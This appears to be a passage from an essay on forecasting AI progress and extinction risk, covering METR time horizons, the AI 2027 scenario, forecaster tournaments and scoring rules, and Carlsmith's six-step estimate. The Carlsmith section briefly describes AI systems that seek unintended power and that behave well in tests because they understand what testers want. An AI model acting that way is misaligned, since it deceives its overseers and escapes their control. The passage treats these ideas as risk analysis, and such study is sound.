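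The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 has a fairly small effect on an arrival date. If a milestone were ten years away at the old pace, it would be about seven years away at Ord's rate and about five at METR's. Both calculations assume that the faster pace lasts. METR saw no major obstacle to that in the next 12 months but wasn't confident. The calculations also assume that the milestone depends on the kind of work that has sped up. If it depends on judgement, it may still be nearly ten years away.

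### Scenario models

A scenario model joins the separate trends into a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then research, each generation helps build the next, and superintelligence exists by the end of 2027.

The designers of a model like this must state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. Critics often challenge the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite by then, whether it started at an hour or a second. Some acceleration is plausible, since a system that can finish a one-year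 project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But in this version of the model, the date depends almost entirely on the assumption rather than on the data.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace. If everything kept to that pace, the events the scenario predicted for late 2027 would happen in 2029.

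Later evidence is mixed. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the model's horizon at 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, while the scenario's steepest curve reached four hours by the end of the year. He called this strong evidence against the curve. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the four-hour prediction came true only a few months late. Rodriguez adds that the doubling METR found at Anthropic came a few months earlier than in the scenario. But Naam finds that the original scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks AI can do.

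The AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Anyone who cites both the graph and the scenario as reasons to expect early superintelligence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

### What should move a forecast

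The table puts the most direct evidence first.

| Evidence | What it measures | What we still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts judge open-ended work | Whether AI can do research that specialists accept | Success spreads to other fields and passes the best humans |
| Success rates on real tasks inside AI companies | How much ordinary research work AI can finish | The company's figures are fair, and harder work will follow |
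| The pace of progress at AI companies | Whether AI development is speeding up | The pace lasts and extends beyond checkable tasks |
| Time horizons | The difficulty of well-specified software tasks AI can do | The trend continues and carries over to messier work |
| Single benchmarks | Skill at one kind of problem | That skill reflects general ability |
| Scenario models | What follows from a set of assumptions | The assumptions are right |

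This evidence supports Häggström's second hypothesis, that superintelligence is within reach by 2100, because AI systems completing longer tasks, rapid gains on unfamiliar games and faster AI development are all more likely if superintelligence is relatively easy to build. Whether it will arrive within the next two or three years is still an open question, because the most direct evidence is limited and so far mostly points against it.

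These observations should move a forecast **earlier**:

- Specialists start accepting the answers that AI agents give to open research questions.
- Success rates on real tasks of a day or more rise as fast as METR's time horizons.
- Several companies sustain a doubled pace for another year, and outsiders can check the data.
- Scores on tests of judgement start rising as quickly as scores in programming.

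And these should move it **later**:

- The time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months or more on METR's new tasks.
- AI systems keep improving at programming and mathematics while their judgement hardly changes.
- Progress slows when companies stop increasing their spending, even though their researchers use better AI.
- Agents take over most of the routine work in AI research, but new models don't improve any faster.

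## Deciding how far to trust the forecasters

Few people can weigh all this evidence themselves, so most rely on experts or people who are good at forecasting. We can check how well a forecaster has done on ordinary questions, but it is much less clear how much we can infer from that record about their forecasts of superintelligence or extinction.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, it should rain on about seven of them. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

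Scoring rules also reward a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 70%, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she gives a 70% chance of rain, she scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 when it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 when it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

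Under both rules, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks rain is 70% likely and says so, she should expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, she should expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

The two rules differ most on rare events. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but recoverable. Her logarithmic score is minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Exaggerating a tiny risk worsens either score very little. If she says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, then each time the event doesn't happen, her Brier score is worse by 0.0001 and her logarithmic score by 0.01.

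### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say. The second bonus was a substitute for rewarding accuracy, because forecasts that run to 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants.

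| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for mass death, six for extinction and eight for extinction caused by AI. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

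Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proven wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

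The format may have been part of the problem. In the comments under the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. But a smaller follow-up study suggests that better conversations wouldn't have helped much. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, yet hardly converged. The institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. On average, the participants expected the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

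Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because most participants gave low estimates, and any of them would have predicted the rest well by assuming that others agreed with them.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and AI did better than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened:

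| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each column as a single forecaster, the experts gave these outcomes, on average, about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results share a cause, better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

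The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups expected too much progress, but the experts overestimated it more. In 2024, 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide were captured from the air, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports.

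Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line.

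Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so we can't use these scores to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction risk.

The scores do give us a reason to distrust the dates that superforecasters gave in 2022 for the arrival of advanced AI, and their risk estimates depend partly on those dates. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, to at least 1.5%. Someone who thinks their dates were too late should therefore raise their original estimate of 0.38%, but has no reason to raise it as far as the AI experts' figure, let alone to 25%.

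### Whether experts or good forecasters do better over decades

Superforecasters earned their name on questions that closed within about two years, and there is little evidence about anyone's skill over longer periods. One of the few studies, *Long range subjective probability* (2016), examines forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage.

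Expertise can therefore be useful for decades on some subjects. Nobody knows whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or like borders. Building a bomb or a large AI system requires particular materials and skills that a specialist can track. But specialists have no past cases to help them judge whether a superintelligence would obey people.

Rare disasters are hard to forecast, even for forecasters with excellent records. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, thinks warning people about threats to a whole system matters more than avoiding false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) objects that deciding how many false alarms to accept requires at least a tacit estimate of how likely the disaster is. But it concedes that nobody knows how much superforecasting methods improve estimates of rare, high-impact events.

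### Newer panels

The institute's standing panel gives it more chances to compare forecasts with events. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast METR's longest AI time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which was already close to the year-end forecasts.

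The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, which is a catastrophe but not extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

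These answers let us estimate how much a mistake about speed would matter. Suppose these are the only two scenarios and a forecaster thinks the rapid one is 20% likely. His overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If he should have given the rapid scenario a 50% chance, his overall estimate should have been 6%. That correction is substantial but much smaller than the gaps between individual forecasters.

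### How the question changes a small number

Members of the public gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when the institute asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 30 million, more than a million times lower.

Percentages may lead people towards numbers between 1 and 99, since they usually see percentages in that range. The examples may have pulled people the other way, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. An employee of the institute commented under the announcement of the results that he or she expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and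 still transform the estimates. Karger says that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and the institute's 2025 article on accuracy lists better methods for this among its planned work.

Wording also affects specialists' answers to easier questions. When *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers, it asked some for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance, such as 50%, of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. Both versions concern the same relationship between year and probability, so the answers should agree, but they differed for every milestone. The paper averaged the two sets of answers, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't show that either is right.

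It would help if surveys about extinction routinely asked half the respondents for percentages and the other half for odds. If the estimate changes a hundredfold between the two formats, it is too imprecise for its second decimal place to be meaningful.

### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that a forecaster could justify an extinction estimate in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

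The first is a reference class, the set of past cases we use to estimate how likely a new event is. An insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

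The second is a theory. Nobody has seen a huge asteroid hit Earth, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often huge ones hit. AI forecasters have no such theory, because the unknowns concern technology and politics.

The third is the forecaster's record. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because elections have nothing to do with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same applies to people who have forecast elections, wars or test scores and now forecast extinction.

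The two critics grant that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so their case is weaker for some parts of the claim than for others. An arrival date depends on computing power, money and research, all of which have a past record, and they themselves approve of forecasting AI milestones. People can also count how often AI agents disobey. The objection is strongest for what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence, because there is almost nothing to count.

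They also advise anyone who must use such estimates to prefer the superforecasters' figures, because trained forecasters have usually beaten subject experts. But the tournament's first results, which came out after they wrote this, show that the two groups did equally well overall and that the experts did better on AI, so the advice no longer has much support.

### Would anyone notice a forecaster who exaggerates?

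Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion (10¹²) for a better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

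The calculation assumes that F and G answer *different* questions, so one of them may be lucky with a few hundred close elections, which would outweigh F's tiny advantage. On this assumption, the calculation's numbers are not exaggerated. Filling in the constants it omits raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion.

But in a tournament everyone can answer the *same* questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out. Writing ε for G's minimum of 1%, the calculation for the logarithmic score is roughly this:

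1. On a question whose true probability p is below ε, F's expected lead is about p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.
2. The average lead over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G tie, is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question.
3. The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck moves it, is also about ε²/4 per question.
4. After N questions F expects to lead by Nε²/4, and the standard deviation of the lead is √(Nε²/4). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations.
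5. So N = 1.645² × 4/ε², which is about 108,000.

For the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3. This gives N = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

Even this is far more questions than anyone could answer, but 99 in every 100 are wasted because F and G give the same answer to them. If we asked only questions with a true probability below 1%, we would need a hundredth as many.

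| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, any probability (AI as Normal Technology) | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| The same for both, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate because only about five in a thousand such events would happen, and the method in step 4 works best with larger numbers. A research project with a thousand questions would be large but possible.

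Gross exaggeration is easier still to catch. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so G's forecasts would already look suspicious.

Testing G on rare events wouldn't settle whether G's skill transfers to forecasts about AI. Somebody would have to write hundreds of questions about events such as earthquakes and coups, which don't all depend on the same war or financial crisis. G could pass that test and still exaggerate the danger from AI a thousandfold, or understate it.

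Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. But they also note that the rules reward giving the average of the range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. Her average is about 0.5%, which is the right probability for someone in her position, even though it looks close to the top of the range. If she picked at random between two coins that landed heads 1% and 0.001% of the time, she would get heads about 0.5% of the time.

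Their worry about groupthink is harder to answer. The tournament paid people to predict one another's forecasts, and its medians are now public. Participants in a future tournament may move towards 0.38% or 3% just because they expect others to, so closer agreement wouldn't necessarily mean anyone had learned anything.

### Molly Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, one of Karger's co-authors on the tournament paper, thinks numerical forecasts are useful even for events without a clear reference class, partly because they show how much someone's view changes when something happens. She points to Metaculus, where the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was still divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't prove much, but people who waited for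 a perfect reference class would have had less information.

She also imagines two people who disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. One puts it at 10% and the other at one in a million. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worried person had thought such an attack 80% likely, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%. The sceptic had given it a 1% chance, so theirs rises to one in a thousand.

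The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to that average, which is ten times her starting figure of one in a million. She must either start with a higher estimate or expect to raise it less. This error supports Hickman's main point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that she was "not very worried" and would become "more worried".

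Consistent numbers can still be wrong. Hickman suggests that if someone is always surprised by the pace of AI progress, we should be slower to believe them when they dismiss AI as hype. That is fair for claims about progress, but the tournament's results don't support extending it to claims about extinction.

### Seventy years of predicting AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. About a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and those that had already failed.

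Twenty years is a convenient distance for a forecast because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. If experts say "twenty years" whether or not AI is close, their forecast is almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The old failures show that this kind of intuition was unreliable, but they don't show that AI is still far off, since experts who always say "twenty years" will eventually be right.

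The early enthusiasts expected AI too soon, while the tournament's participants in 2022 expected progress to be slower than it was, so anyone who corrects today's forecasts for "the usual bias" has to say which direction they mean. It is safer to ask what a forecast depends on. If a forecaster gives a trend and says what would break it, others can learn from the forecast even if it is wrong, which they can't do if the forecaster gives only a date.

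### Who becomes a forecaster

AI researchers and forecasters are self-selected groups. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that will find it easier to imagine AI ending the world. They add that in some circles, giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize extinction risks. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That may explain part of the gap between the groups, although some experts may have joined the movement because their work had already worried them.

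The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). One commenter suggests that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily persuaded that AI could kill everyone. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

Other kinds of selection push estimates down. Forecasters become superforecasters by doing well on questions where usually nothing dramatic happens, which rewards betting that the world will stay much as it is. That habit works very well for questions about next year, but people who carry it too far won't be found out until something unprecedented happens. Employees of AI companies have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology being acceptable, and those who come to think it too dangerous may leave. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimating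 the risk because they think it is up to the people who want to restrict AI to justify their numbers (see "What standard of evidence a public decision needs"). Someone who only wants the best estimate has to consider the reasons for both overestimating and underestimating the risk.

Another commenter noticed that some forecasters with outstanding recent results, including Metaculus and the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. He admitted that he had only a few examples and might have noticed them because he agreed with them. Even so, it is too simple to say that good forecasters aren't worried about AI.

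We can't cancel these biases against each other, because nobody knows how large they are. But agreement between people with opposite leanings is harder to explain by bias. In the 22-person study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly grave collapse in population and wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. However, both groups shared a willingness to spend dozens of hours thinking about AI risk, which is itself a leaning.

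## Estimating the risk, and allowing for a flawed argument

A forecaster who only states that the chance of extinction from AI is 0.38% or 3% gives other people very little to check. If she builds the number from steps, they can at least see which step they disagree with. The best-known estimate of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021 while he was working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

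### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what more power would let them do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. They needn't be superintelligent. They might seek power that nobody meant them to have, because power is useful for almost any goal.

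| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
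| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step only a 40% probability, partly because companies have good reasons not to release a system they distrust, and ordinary tests should reveal many problems. But a system might behave well in tests because it understands what the testers want to see. People might also use a system they distrust because it is so useful. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees engineered to be smarter than people and willing to design vaccines in return for food. In a bad enough pandemic, somebody would use them despite the danger.

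The fourth and fifth steps could fail because people learn from smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. The break-in makes the third step more likely, because it is evidence that developers find such behaviour hard to prevent, but it makes the fourth less likely if they respond well.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Faster progress in AI can't easily explain the whole increase. The last four steps multiply to 9.9%, so the total would be just under 10% even if he were certain of the first two. Unless he had given more weight to dangers outside these steps, he must have become more worried about at least one of the last four.

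He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously. When he used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Whether a long chain hides some of the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low a figure if the estimator forgets that the steps are connected. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems are equally likely to turn out easy or hard to control. Each of two failures has a 10% chance if control is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But once the first failure has happened, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. The chance of both is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%.

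The number of steps also affects the estimate. Many people are reluctant to give any step more than 90%. If every step gets 90%, a chain of six comes to 53% and a chain of twenty to 12%, so a sceptic can lower the estimate for almost any risk by dividing it into more steps. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith checked for it by merging his six steps into three and giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was about 4.6%, close to his first answer, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

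A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for routes like these. He left out the possibility that people would use obedient AI systems to do terrible things, so his figure doesn't cover every existential risk from AI.

### Whether a vivid story exaggerates it

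The opposite complaint is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a break can't both happen unless the break does. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

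Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

The right criticism of an estimate depends on how the forecaster reached it. If she imagined the outcome and judged how likely it felt, breaking the story into steps will usually lower her estimate, and it should. If she multiplied the probabilities of many steps, she should merge some of them and check whether the result changes much. It also helps to estimate the chance that things go *well*, step by step. If that comes to 60% and her chance of disaster comes to 5%, her estimates leave 35 percentage points unaccounted for.

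### Averaging a range

Many people would give a range, not a single number. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The ordinary mean is (20% + 0.2%)/2 = 10.1%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is √(0.2 × 0.002) = 0.02, or 2%. This is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, so it looks like a sensible compromise.

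The geometric mean, though, is the wrong number for calculating an expected cost. An insurer might cover 1,000 boats, half of which have a hidden fault that gives them a 20% chance of sinking this year. The others have a 0.2% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. She should expect to lose 100 faulty boats and one sound one, or 10.1% of the total. If she used the geometric mean, she would set aside enough money for only 20 boats and go bankrupt. The same calculation applies to our single future. If a catastrophe would cost L, its expected cost is 0.5 × 20% × L + 0.5 × 0.2% × L, or 10.1% of L.

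Medians cause a similar problem. Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 25%. The median is 0.4%, and it would still be 0.4% if the last forecaster had said 99%. Someone who thinks the five are equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is 5.7%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more, so their mean must have been at least 3.75%.

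One extreme answer can dominate a mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one crank says 100%, the mean is 1.1%, mostly because of the crank. His answer should get less weight because there is little reason to believe him. There are also reasonable arguments for using a geometric mean to combine people's answers into one forecast. But once someone has decided how likely each possible value of the risk is, the expected harm depends on the ordinary mean of those values, weighted by their likelihood.

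### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much the choice of average matters. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate a version of Carlsmith's steps. They were to assume that AGI would be invented, and there was no 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI system would cause an existential catastrophe.

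Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates gave as the headline estimate.

The simulation does produce many low results, because one very low answer in a chain pulls the whole product down and no high answer can make up for it, since a probability can't exceed 100%. But it does little to lower the mean, which is the figure used to calculate an expected loss. When a computer picks the answers for different steps independently, the mean of the products should be close to the product of the means, which is 18.7%. Bates puts the simple mean at "perhaps around 15%". So most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average.

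The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. The mean is misleading there, because the average number of civilisations doesn't determine how likely it is that there are none. Bates quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is an even chance that we are alone. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so its mean is the probability of catastrophe.

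The random mixing also ignores correlations between a person's answers at different steps. Someone who expects AI to be hard to control at one step will probably expect the same at the next, but the computer may pair her answer at the first step with an optimist's at the second. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. When the respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%, somewhat higher than the product of the steps.

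Bates has a better argument about what to study. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, finding out which is worth a lot of money. In the simulation, whether people could contain a misbehaving system was one of the answers that best separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Bates also did not consider a 1.6% risk negligible. A potential bone-marrow donor told that the operation had a 1.6% chance of death would have to think very hard about it.

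### When the argument itself may be wrong

Everything so far assumes that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Ord and colleagues ask what to believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*, and the argument may contain a mistake.

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen either when A is true or when it is false, and those two cases can't overlap, so we add their probabilities:

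P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is read as "the probability of X if A is true". In their example, the report gives P(X|A) as one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

1. The sound case contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion.
2. The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
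3. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so checking it is far more useful than refining the one-in-a-billion estimate. A second argument helps even more if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

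A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers go unnoticed.

They also apply the correction to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimated risk is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who thinks their argument is probably wrong should therefore raise the report's estimate about a hundredfold.

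### Three places to look for the mistake

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model applies it to a particular case, for instance by deciding which planets matter to an asteroid's path. The calculation gets a number out of the model. If the calculation's reliability doesn't depend on the other two, then

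P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated that the planet had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.

Calculations are wrong more often than we would like. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and a mistake can kill the patient.

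The Los Alamos designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test on 1 March 1954, used a flawed **model**. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the very large contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Los Alamos was also where physicists had worked out that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the air. In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe, through an intermediary, about the three-in-a-million risk that Compton was supposed to have accepted. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe was certain the air wouldn't ignite, and he may well have been right, but Castle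 Bravo is a reason not to put the risk at zero even when an excellent physicist is certain.

### The collider at Brookhaven

The most careful safety arguments of this kind concern particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. One fear was that the collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet was stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb one nucleus after another until the Earth had become a ball about 200 metres across.

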